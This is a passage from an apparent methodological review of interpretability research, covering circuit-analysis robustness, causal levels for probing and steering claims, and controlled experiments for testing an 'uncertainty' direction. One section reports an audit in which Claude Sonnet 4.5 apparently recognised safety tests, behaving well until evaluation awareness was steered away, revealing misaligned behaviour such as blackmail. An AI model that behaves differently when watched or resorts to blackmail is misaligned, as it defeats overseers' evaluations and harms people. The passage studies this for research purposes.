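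Their experiment on artificial data is stronger evidence against trusting the usual scores, because they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. They generated activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

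A result can beat a random baseline and still depend on the analyst's settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures this dependence for circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections proposed as the mechanism behind a behaviour. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would write the same statement about the same model.

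The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 32,491 connections by Mahale's count. The task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, with every option taken from published software:

- the formula that scores the connections
- the method of ablating the rest of the model
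- the altered text that some ablation methods use
- the metric for evaluating a circuit
- the cutoff that decides how many connections to keep
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Mahale registered the plan before the main run. One scoring formula crashed every time, which left 1,320 combinations of the settings for finding circuits. Evaluating each combination with four metrics and three cutoffs gave 15,840 analyses. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the cutoff, and the other 7,561 each produced one.

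A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour mainly arises (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two analyses "flip" if their statements differ. If n_c analyses give statement c and there are N analyses in all, the share of pairs that flip is

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If six of ten analyses pointed to early layers and four to late ones, the flip rate would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 0.53. Mahale found 0.73. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the analyses. The next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28% and contradicts the first about where the behaviour arises.

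Mahale then compared only pairs of analyses that shared a given choice, to see how much agreement would improve if everyone made that choice the same way.

| What the pairs share | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.73 | – |
| Evaluation metric | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Ablation method | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Scoring formula | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Cutoff | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Altered text | 0.71 | 0.02 |
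| Prompt wording | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Sample of prompts | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Circuit size | 0.27 | 0.46 |

The metric matters most of the seven choices, but holding it constant reduces the disagreement by only 0.14. Repeating an analysis with new random samples, the easiest check to run, would have revealed almost none of the disagreement.

The last row makes the headline figure less alarming. Circuit size is an outcome of the analysis, and it varied widely. A third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Agreeing on a size in advance would reduce disagreement more than fixing any one of the seven settings, though analysts would still disagree in 27% of pairs.

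Mahale counts a setting as defensible if published software offers it, but a competent analyst would also reject a circuit that performs the task badly. Average accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 depending on circuit size. If the test is a choice between the two names, 0.51 is barely better than guessing, so some of the disagreement comes from circuits too inaccurate to report. These circuits may not explain all of the disagreement, because circuits with 2,000 connections still flipped in 57% of pairs. The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a second study on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

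Such a sweep reveals the forking paths that Gelman and Loken described, but different analyses can still agree on a false conclusion. Devbunova's standard probe tracked benchmark format rather than evaluation in all five layers she reports, because the training data had the same confound each time.

### Striking patterns as evidence

Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones of the same sizes. Across all sizes, the random circuits flipped less often (0.68 against 0.73), so the discovery methods seemed to do worse than chance. With size held fixed, the random circuits flipped more often, in 42% of pairs against 27% for the discovered ones. Large random circuits had lowered the overall rate for random circuits because they touch every part of the model and so always yield the same statement.

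*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 Anthropic essay by Olah and Jermyn, warns that a summary statistic reduces rich data to one value and hides the rest. Its example is Anscombe's quartet, a group of datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation that look completely different when plotted. Researchers in a mature field know which few hypotheses are plausible and which measurement would distinguish them. Interpretability researchers often know neither, so they can measure a metric carefully without knowing whether it tracks the property they care about. Olah and Jermyn report that in their own work on a method for training sparse autoencoders, the statistics looked promising until someone inspected the features.

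Olah and Jermyn argue that qualitative evidence can be rigorous too. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, he needed no significance test, because neither noise nor a flaw in the lens could have produced something so intricate. They call this the "signal of structure", meaning a pattern so complex that it must reflect the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. Such a pattern is convincing even if the researcher picked it from hundreds of dull ones.

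The argument works well for ruling out chance but less well for ruling out other sources of structure, a limit Olah and Jermyn accept. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision, can look highly structured because the image itself is. The random Pythia networks have the same problem. A feature that responds to "vegetables" in passage after passage is clearly not noise, but it may only reflect regularity that was already in the text.

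A striking pattern is therefore strong evidence about a network only when the researcher can rule out the input as its source. One of Olah and Jermyn's examples, an orderly pattern in the weights connecting curve-detecting neurons in an image model, nearly meets this condition because the weights stay the same whatever image the model receives. The hedged answers in the uncertainty example do not meet it. A long run of them at one end of several thousand sorted answers is very unlikely to be chance, but the hedging was in the text the model processed. Even if a random copy failed to reproduce the pattern, that would show only that training matters, and the model could have learned a cautious writing style rather than a sense of its own uncertainty.

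Reading examples is still essential because it reveals differences that no existing metric measures. Heap and colleagues noticed informally that many autoencoder features respond to only one or a few tokens. They then defined a measure of this, token spread, which distinguished the trained network from the random ones when the interpretability score could not.

### The minimum robustness information

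For regulatory documents, Mahale proposes that analysts declare the full range of defensible settings and report what share of the analyses supports the most common statement. The study sets possible pass marks at 80%, 90% and 95%. An exploratory finding does not need to reach them, but readers can't judge it without some of the same information. A claim about a direction, feature or circuit should carry at least:

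- the result on a null baseline beside the main result, with the type of baseline and the number of random copies
- the choices that the researcher varied, the options she tried for each, and the choices she left untested
- the share of analyses that reached the same conclusion, and the number that gave no usable result
- the choice that changed the conclusion most, with the results broken down by it
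- a few randomly chosen examples, so that readers can see what the average score describes

The invented team could use four sentences and an appendix of examples to report how its result depends on its choices: "We repeated the analysis for every combination of three layers, two token positions, two rules for marking half-right answers and two ways of computing the direction. Hedged answers were over-represented at the low end in 19 of the 24 analyses, and all five exceptions used the earliest layer. None of 100 randomised copies of the model showed the pattern as strongly. We did not vary the set of questions or the model."

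## Matching the wording of a claim to its evidence

The invented team could find hedged answers at the low end in all 24 of its analyses and still be wrong about what they mean. Robustness checks help show whether a pattern exists, but "the model represents its own uncertainty" is a claim about what the pattern stands for and what the model does with it. In their 2026 position paper, Joshi and colleagues propose matching such claims to the evidence using a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels according to the kind of evidence that could answer them.

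### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. Let h be the activations at some layer and y the model's response, either refusal or compliance.

- Association: do the activations predict whether the model refuses? In symbols, p(y | h) ≠ p(y).
- Intervention: does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? In symbols, p(y | do(h := h′)) ≠ p(y).
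- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt, where the model complied, would different activations have made it refuse?

do(h := h′) means that the researcher sets the activations to h′ directly instead of waiting for an input that produces them. The difference matters because an earlier layer might detect a harmful request and affect both h and the refusal by separate routes. The activations would then predict refusal very well, but replacing them would not affect whether the model refuses. Evidence at one level therefore does not support a claim at a higher level.

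Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background conditions of the observed case, change one variable, and recompute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional. This seems too strict for claims about activations. A researcher can hold the background conditions fixed by rerunning the model on the same prompt, with the same random seed and one activation changed, and the model's weights determine everything that follows. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to check. To test "Had the model been more certain, it would not have hedged", a researcher must know which change in the activations amounts to being more certain, and that is the interpretation in dispute.

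### What each method supports

The table applies the levels to the common tools.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The property can be read from this layer | The model uses the property |
| Steering | Adding this vector changes the output on the tested prompts | The vector stands for one concept, which the model itself uses |
| Ablation | Removing this component changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | The component does this job and no other |
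| Activation patching | Replacing these activations changes or restores the behaviour | These activations are the whole mechanism |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature with a label | The label predicts when the feature is active | The feature is a unit of the model's own computation |

Probing results are the easiest to overstate. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can score well by memorising which words have the property it is meant to detect. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and measure how well a probe learns them. Even a probe that passes this check may have found information that the model ignores. To test whether a model used the information, Elazar and colleagues removed the directions that probes had found and measured how much the model's performance fell.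 According to Joshi and colleagues, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how important the property was to the model's task.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal components drive a concept probe's score and which drive the model's output, and found no overlap between the two sets in two model families. It concludes that "knowing and saying" use distinct circuits. It would be closer to the measurement to say that separate sets of components drive the probe's score and the model's output, which leaves open whether the score reflects what the model knows.

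For sparse autoencoders, the main gap between claim and evidence is that finding a feature doesn't show it is one of the model's basic concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites experiments by Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and some of the larger one's features could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one. A researcher who calls a feature one of the model's basic concepts would have to explain why her autoencoder was the right size.

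### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and uniqueness

Papers that report interventions often call a component "responsible" for a behaviour, a word that can mean four different things. The component is sufficient if activating or restoring it produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour stops without it. An intervention is specific if it changes that behaviour and leaves others unchanged. The component is unique if no other component would pass the same tests.

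When a behaviour depends on two components, one of them can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Suppose either component A or component B is enough to produce the behaviour in one model, while both have to be active in another. A researcher can test whether A is necessary by breaking it in a normal run, and whether it is sufficient by restoring it alone in a run where both are broken.

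| How the model works | Break A in a normal run | Restore only A in a broken run | Conclusion about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | Behaviour continues | Behaviour returns | Sufficient, not necessary |
| A and B are both required | Behaviour stops | Behaviour does not return | Necessary, not sufficient |

In the first model, a researcher who only breaks components one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that counterfactual tests predictably miss causes when several are each sufficient. In the second model, someone who only restores components would make the same mistake. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse the advice to run both kinds of patching. Even then, a null result from ablation is weak evidence because, as Lin and Liu note, the model may spread a concept over many components, so that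 removing one has little effect.

Claiming that an intervention has a specific effect requires measuring what else it changes. One vector restored a small model's accuracy on contradictions, but when Yuan and Vlachos applied it to items the model already got right, the results no longer supported calling it a repair. The team in the invented example has measured only hedging, so it does not know whether steering also made the answers longer, more formal or less accurate.

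Uniqueness is the hardest to establish. Changing "we found a circuit that performs the task" to "we found the circuit" adds the claim that no other circuit performs it. Joshi and colleagues point out that this error is not a confusion of levels, since the evidence and the claim can both be interventional and the evidence may still fit many circuits equally well.

### Why steering does not establish representation

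Steering can work even when the added vector doesn't represent the concept in question. In the last layer, a model scores each possible next token by comparing the activation with a vector for that token. Adding the vector for "perhaps" would make almost any language model hedge more, but the vector stands for a word, and nobody would say it represents the model's uncertainty. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the effect of steering depended largely on how well the added direction lined up with output tokens. A nonlinear readout could recover five families of facts from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but they had no such alignment there. The success or failure of steering is therefore poor evidence about whether a concept is present.

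The vector that steers a model is also not the only one that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approximate the effect of a steering vector v at strength α as

output scores after steering ≈ output scores before + αJv

The matrix J describes how each output score responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. If another vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv. The vectors v and v + v₀ point in different directions but steer the model identically, so observing the output can't show which of them "is" the concept.

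To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and then repeated the steering with random perpendicular vectors added. Classifier ratings of the outputs differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. Researchers conventionally treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

The experiment is weaker than the algebra. J changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to be inert on all of them, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the inactive directions they estimated are the ones their proof requires. The random vectors were not inert, since for formality in the Qwen model, steering moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7 and the random addition moved them by a further 40.9. The tables also don't list how much steering changed the traits, and if it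 changed them little, any two vectors would look alike. The experiment still supports the more modest claim that quite different vectors can receive the same score on a behavioural test, which means the score does not single out one of them.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, tested a rival explanation that is particularly close to the uncertainty example. They define the mass of an answer as the total probability of all the continuations that express it:

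mass of answer a = Σ P(continuation), over all continuations that give answer a

Yu and colleagues propose that directions named after correctness or safety actually follow this mass. Correct answers tend to be the ones to which a model assigns the highest probability, so correctness and mass usually agree. To separate the two, they built a vector from correct and wrong answers and applied it both to questions where the correct answer had more mass and to questions where the wrong answer did. In Gemma-3-4B, on questions about social bias and safety, the vector favoured whichever answer already had more mass, even when that answer was wrong.

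Yu and colleagues trained some probes only on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable answer as the positive example. On two of the datasets, these probes still picked out correct answers better than an average log-probability baseline. A researcher who saw only the probes' accuracy might have claimed that they detect truth.

This rival explanation partly supports the invented team's interpretation. If the team's correctness direction follows answer probability, it tracks something close to what the team means by uncertainty. Yu and colleagues also found that a linear probe, applied to activations from before the answer begins, correctly predicted 63% to 78% of the time which of two questions would produce more varied answers, compared with 50% for guessing. That makes the uncertainty interpretation more plausible before considering the team's steering result, but it does not make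 that result stronger evidence.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses a version of the philosopher Harding's criteria for representation. Under this version, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the model uses that information in its task, and if they can misrepresent it, so that an intervention could make the model act as though the property were present when it is not. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to the last criterion, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself.

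The hypothetical team's evidence falls short even without that requirement. The team has no measure of uncertainty, so it cannot show that the activations carry the information. It steered the model by adding a vector from outside, which does not show that the values the model itself produces along that direction affect its answers.

### The three claims reworded

The project note could make the following claims instead:

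1. On the questions we used to compute it, the direction gives correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones on average. We have not tested it on new questions.
2. Adding the direction at the chosen layer made hedging less frequent on the questions we tried, and subtracting it made hedging more frequent. We did not compare it with random directions or measure what else changed.
3. Hedged answers cluster at the low end of the direction. After seeing this, we formed the hypothesis that the direction tracks the model's uncertainty. A cautious writing style, answer length or correctness itself could produce the same cluster.

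The original second claim was already at the right level and only needed a narrower scope. The third needed the most work because it combined an observation with a guess. Replacing "represents" with "correlates with" would not have been enough. "The direction correlates with the model's uncertainty" is an associational claim, the weakest kind, but the team has no evidence even for that, because it observed hedging, not uncertainty.

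Pearl's levels help with choosing verbs, but nouns can overstate the evidence just as easily. Joshi and colleagues argue that a label such as "honesty" belongs to a direction together with the dataset used to find it, because another dataset might suggest a different label for the same direction, as happened with the BERT neurons. Naming the contrast, as in "the direction from incorrect to correct trivia answers", avoids this problem, though the phrase is longer.

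### A count of overstated claims

To find out how often papers use stronger words than their methods support, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers published from 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, extracted 186 claims and gave each two levels, one for the method and one for the wording. A linear probe counted as level 1 and activation patching as level 2. On the wording side, "is decodable from" counted as level 1, "mediates" as level 2, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as level 3. The gap is then

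gap = max(0, level of the wording − level of the method)

One claim had no classifiable method. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) were worded more strongly than their method supported. The wording was one level too high in 41.1% of claims, typically because a paper used patching and wrote about "the circuit". It was two levels too high in 12.4%, as when a paper trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" the property. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting the 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb as overstated, the share fell to 47%.

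The rate was the same in abstracts and elsewhere, at 53%. Pressure to be brief is therefore not the explanation.

These percentages depend heavily on who does the coding. Seven language models classified the same claims with identical instructions. Their agreement on the level of the wording was moderate, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), below the 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven agreed on only 34% of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for one model to 66% for another, a much wider spread than the difference between the strict and lenient totals. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share was 41.9% instead of 53.5%. Because the models were probably trained on overlapping text, their agreement could also reflect a shared bias.

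Some of the coding rules are also debatable. A hedge did not lower a claim's level, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The coding instructions put "encodes" at level 3, but a checklist for authors at the end of the same paper lists "X encodes Y" under association. A probing paper that uses the verb therefore got the largest possible gap in the study, but would have no gap under the checklist.

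The study by Joshi and colleagues supports the conclusion that a reader often cannot infer the method from the verb used to state a claim. They say explicitly that it does not show interpretability findings to be unreliable. One of their examples is a paper whose wording was up to two levels too strong, although several groups had replicated its findings.

### Stating the assumptions

Even a correctly worded causal claim relies on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to leave only one answer. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the chosen components include every path by which the behaviour arises, patching does not activate a normally dormant path, and the chosen metric captures the behaviour of interest. They want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and, if so, on what basis. They also want a numbered section that lists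 the assumptions, gives a test for each or states what would count against it, and explains how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. Their proposal follows econometrics, where this kind of disclosure is routine. It has not ended disputes there, but it has given critics something specific to dispute.

The hypothetical team would have to write down its assumptions, including that its vector changes nothing relevant except uncertainty and that counting hedging words is a good measure of expressed uncertainty. The first assumption looks doubtful as soon as it is stated plainly.

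Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some in passing. Five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without explaining why it supported the claim, and three more did so partially. For instance, a paper might report that ablating a circuit changes the output and take this as proof that the circuit is the mechanism. The two papers that kept validation and identification apart were both studies of how such methods fail.

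The audit is small, Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person did the coding. The field also has no convention of writing the missing sections, so their absence is less surprising than it sounds. The count of five is more informative because it reflects how the papers argue rather than how they arrange their headings.

An extension to 30 papers adds little evidence. Two coders found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them, which Lin and Liu call a robust finding. But the coders had only titles, abstracts and details such as venue and year, and they couldn't tell from an abstract whether the full paper had such a section. Using the same material, Lin and Liu counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted a metric for an assumption, depending on how they settled disagreements. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's κ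 = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The case for disclosure therefore has to rest mainly on the argument for it and on the ten papers that were searched in full.

### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers think this concern with causal wording misses the point of the work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now judges a project by a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researcher that she had moved closer to that goal. The team says it learned little from spending six months improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations. It learned more by testing, and mostly disproving, a prediction that probes built on autoencoder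 features would cope better with unfamiliar data.

The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, computed from a single pair of prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. Using the vector improved the audit even though nobody could fully explain what it did.

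Google DeepMind also accepts a proxy task that a researcher chooses after seeing the results. One project found autoencoder features that seemed to respond to whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made the model invent answers or say "I don't know". The DeepMind team concedes that there are many ways to find a vector that disrupts "I don't know" replies, but it counts this result as validation because the search that found the features made no reference to refusing. The hypothetical team could make a similar argument, since it computed its direction from correctness, but its case is weaker because hedging is a likely confound in its dataset.

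Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. In the Sonnet audit, the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case it caused the 8% instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility in a footnote and does not think it happened, but calls it an important confounder to check. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without producing blackmail, one of the behaviours the auditors were looking for, so success at suppressing talk of tests did not determine a vector's other effects.

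The two sides are closer than they first appear. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, which is a rival explanation for its score. It also prefers the wording "steering with this vector made from eval-related prompts increases blackmail" to the claim that a feature represents evaluation awareness. That wording specifies the contrast, the intervention and the outcome, as Joshi and colleagues would want. A pragmatist can stop there if she only needs the vector to work under the conditions she tested. To conclude that Sonnet would misbehave at that rate when it believes nobody is testing it, she has to rule out the confounder.

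### Whether "encodes" is harmless

Many researchers would answer that everyone in the field knows what "encodes" means, and they would be partly right. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" and find three main senses. An internal state may represent something because it carries information about that thing, because the information is in a form the system could use, or because the system does use it. The first sense is the weakest and is common in machine learning, where any layer's activations are called a "representation" of the input. Baker and colleagues do not rank it below the others, since different projects need different senses. An author who writes "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the property is therefore not making a mistake.

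A claim can overstate its evidence when a word changes meaning between the experiment and the conclusion. Baker and colleagues describe this problem in neuroscience, where a study may show only that neurons respond to a stimulus, while readers take "represents" to imply that other brain regions use the signal. An interpretability paper can make the same mistake if it reports a probe's accuracy as "the model encodes that it is being tested" and then discusses what the model might do with that knowledge.

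A simple check is to replace the verb with the measurement and reread the argument. If "the model encodes X" can become "a linear probe can read X from layer 20" without weakening anything that follows, the argument doesn't depend on the stronger verb. A paper on building a monitor would often pass, because a monitor needs only a readable signal. The invented team's note would fail. "The model represents its own uncertainty" would become "hedged answers have low scores", and readers would learn very little from that about whether the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

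## Experiments that would confirm an interpretation

The invented team has seen hedged answers with low scores and wants to claim that the direction tracks the model's uncertainty. A result supports that claim only if the rival explanations made it less likely, so the team needs answers in which hedging and uncertainty come apart. The same procedure suits most post-hoc hypotheses about a direction:

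1. State the claim and its rivals.
2. Find inputs on which they predict different results.
3. Build a crossed design with every combination of the disputed properties, as Devbunova did with context and format.
4. Freeze the direction, layer, token position and any threshold, so that nobody can adjust them to the new data.
5. Write down the predicted result and the result that would count against the claim.
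6. Run the test on fresh data.
7. Intervene on the activations, using random directions of equal size and unrelated tasks as controls.
8. Repeat the test on new kinds of prompt and on other models.

### Separating uncertainty from hedging

The team claims that an answer scores lower when the model is less certain of it. The main rival explanation is that an answer scores lower when it contains hedging words. The score could instead depend on correctness, answer length or topic.

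To test the claim, the team needs a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on hedging. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which phrases like "I think" and "probably" did not reliably track a model's internal confidence. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured expressed and actual uncertainty separately. A second language model rated how much doubt each answer expressed. To measure the model's actual uncertainty, they sampled several answers to each question and calculated how widely their meanings varied. In Llama 3.1, the correlation between expressed and actual uncertainty was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions but only 0.05 on another. They also found a difference-in-means direction for expressed doubt, and adding it made three models sound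 less certain, so hedging is a serious alternative explanation.

As a simpler measure, the team can ask the model each question 20 times and record the agreement, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Questions with agreement below 50% count as uncertain and those above 90% as certain, and the team drops the rest. The gap between the groups protects against sampling error. If the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, 20 samples will put the question in either group only about 2.5% of the time.

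Refusals need a separate rule because twenty replies of "I don't know" would count as perfect agreement. Ji and colleagues had this problem with their own measure, which assigned low uncertainty to questions the model consistently declined to answer. The team therefore excludes any question that produced a refusal.

Next, the team controls the wording. It takes the most common answer to each question and puts it into one of two sentences, chosen at random: "The answer is Lisbon" or "It might be Lisbon". Both sentences have the same number of words and end with the answer. The team reads the activation at the last token, as before. Half the answers in each group are correct, and every group has the same mix of topics.

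Confident errors will probably be hard to find. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, 2% to 14% of questions, depending on the model, got the same wrong answer in at least four of five samples and no correct answer in any. The 90% rule is stricter, so the team may have to try several thousand questions.

The table gives the average score that each explanation predicts in the four cells.

| Explanation | Certain, plain | Certain, hedged | Uncertain, plain | Uncertain, hedged |
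|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | High | Low | Low |
| Hedging words | High | Low | High | Low |
| Both | Highest | Middle | Middle | Lowest |
| Correctness, length or topic alone | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Obscure subject matter | High | High | Low | Low |

The last row illustrates a possible confound. Models are likely to be less certain about obscure people and places, so a direction that tracked obscurity would produce the same pattern as one that tracked uncertainty. Balancing broad topics such as geography and sport doesn't remove the confound, because each topic includes both famous and obscure subjects.

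Imposing the wording also has a drawback, because the model might not have produced that hedge itself. As a secondary analysis, the team can sort the model's own answers into the same four cells and score them. Ji and colleagues' low correlations suggest that some datasets contain enough hedged but certain answers, and enough plain but uncertain ones, for this analysis.

### How many answers the team needs

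Let d be the true difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. With n answers in each group, the standard error of the estimated difference is √(2/n) in the same units. A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a difference if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of this (80% "power"), the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors away:

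d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d²

To detect an effect of d = 0.5, the team needs 64 certain and 64 uncertain answers, with each group split evenly between the two wordings (32 answers per cell). The same 128 answers can detect a wording effect of the same size with equal power.

Testing whether uncertainty matters more in hedged answers than in plain ones requires comparing two differences, each estimated from half the answers. This doubles the standard error, so detecting a gap of 0.5 between the two differences would require four times as many answers, or 128 per cell.

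An effect of d = 0.5 is modest, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.64. A team that wanted to use the direction as an uncertainty detector should require a larger effect. At d = 1, the AUROC is 0.76, and 16 answers per group would be enough.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) argues that a pilot study can predict the resources needed to certify a claim about a network's mechanism. Researchers could then register the claim with its budget, as in clinical trials. Here, a small pilot would show how many questions the team must try to fill the rarest groups.

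### What each outcome would mean

With 128 answers, the 95% confidence interval for each effect extends 0.35 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The team can therefore write down this rule in advance:

- The effect is present if the whole interval is above zero.
- The effect is absent, or too small to matter, if the whole interval is below 0.5.
- Any other result is unclear.

The effect would count as present if the estimate is at least 0.35 and absent if it is below 0.15. If the true effect is zero, the interval excludes 0.5 about 80% of the time, so the experiment can provide evidence against a claim as well as for it. This is better than treating any non-significant result as evidence of no effect, which would reward a team for collecting too little data.

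| Effect of uncertainty | Effect of hedging words | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | It survives, and the hedging rival fails |
| Absent | Present | It fails, and the team should rename the direction after hedged wording |
| Present | Present | The direction mixes the two |
| Absent | Absent | It fails, and correctness or another balanced property probably produced the original cluster |
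| Either one unclear | | It remains a hypothesis |

The uncertainty interpretation predicts the result in the top row, which requires both effects to come out as expected. If each effect comes out as expected 80% of the time, both will do so only about 64% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the team needs about 42 answers per cell, or 168 in all.

A mixed result is quite likely, because the team's original classes probably differed in both properties. Suppose the effect of uncertainty is 0.8 and the effect of hedging is 0.6. The team could then report that scores fall with lower agreement when the wording is the same, and with hedging when agreement is the same. It could not conclude that a low score means the model is uncertain, because a hedged but certain answer may score almost as low. The team might use the crossed data to compute a direction less affected by hedging, but that would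 be a new hypothesis to test on new answers.

Even the best result would leave some confounds besides obscurity. Agreement can fall because the model doesn't know a fact, for example, or because the question is ambiguous. *U-Space* (2026) reports separate directions for several kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and incompleteness, so the team's direction might track only one of them.

Matched stories can control for the obscurity of the subject. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) uses short puzzles in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The pencil must be in the blue box if the story rules out red and white, but only might be there if the story rules out just white. The subject is the same in both versions, so obscurity can't explain a difference in scores. However, the certain version contains slightly more text,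 and the uncertainty in the other version comes from a missing premise rather than a forgotten fact. A direction that passed both tests would be harder to explain away.

### Steering with adequate controls

The crossed design tests whether the scores track uncertainty. To learn whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, the team has to intervene on it and measure an outcome other than hedging. It could ask the model to write A to answer a question or B to pass, with the meanings of the letters swapped in half the prompts. If the direction carries uncertainty that the model uses, steering towards the low end should make it pass more often. The rival hedging explanation predicts no change, because neither letter is a hedge. Swapping the meanings controls for a vector that merely favours one letter. The team can also ablate the direction to test whether the model needs it for this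 choice.

Uncertain answers may change under almost any disturbance. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, steering towards "unknown" mainly affected uncertain errors, meaning wrong answers that a model seldom repeated. A random direction with the same effect on neutral text also made the models decline more of these questions, though only by 1 to 9 percentage points. At higher strengths, the random direction affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. So an effect concentrated on uncertain questions is not enough to show that a direction is about uncertainty.

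One random direction is a weak control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the single random direction moved the measured outcome by up to 7.8 percentage points, although the chosen direction had much larger effects. The team should test several hundred random directions and count how many move the outcome at least as much as the chosen one.

Even several hundred random directions mainly rule out that any push would work, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to the direction under test and to anything similar to it. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore used three kinds of control to test a direction meant to make the open model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Like Sadeghi and Becker, they matched the directions by their effect on neutral text, since directions of equal length can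 disturb a model very differently.

| Control directions (320 of each) | Spread of cosine with the tested direction | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 0.34 | 3.84 |
| Rebuilt after randomly swapping labels within pairs | 0.58 | 4.12 |

The tested direction had an average effect of 4.23. It passed against the two random families at the 1% level but narrowly failed against the relabeled one, with a corrected p-value of 0.016. All four relabeled directions that beat it had cosines above 0.8 with it. Randomly swapping labels often leaves part of what the pairs have in common, and rescaling makes that part large again, so the relabeled control was partly a copy of the tested direction. Luo and colleagues still kept the negative verdict their rules required and reported the cosine analysis as post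 hoc.

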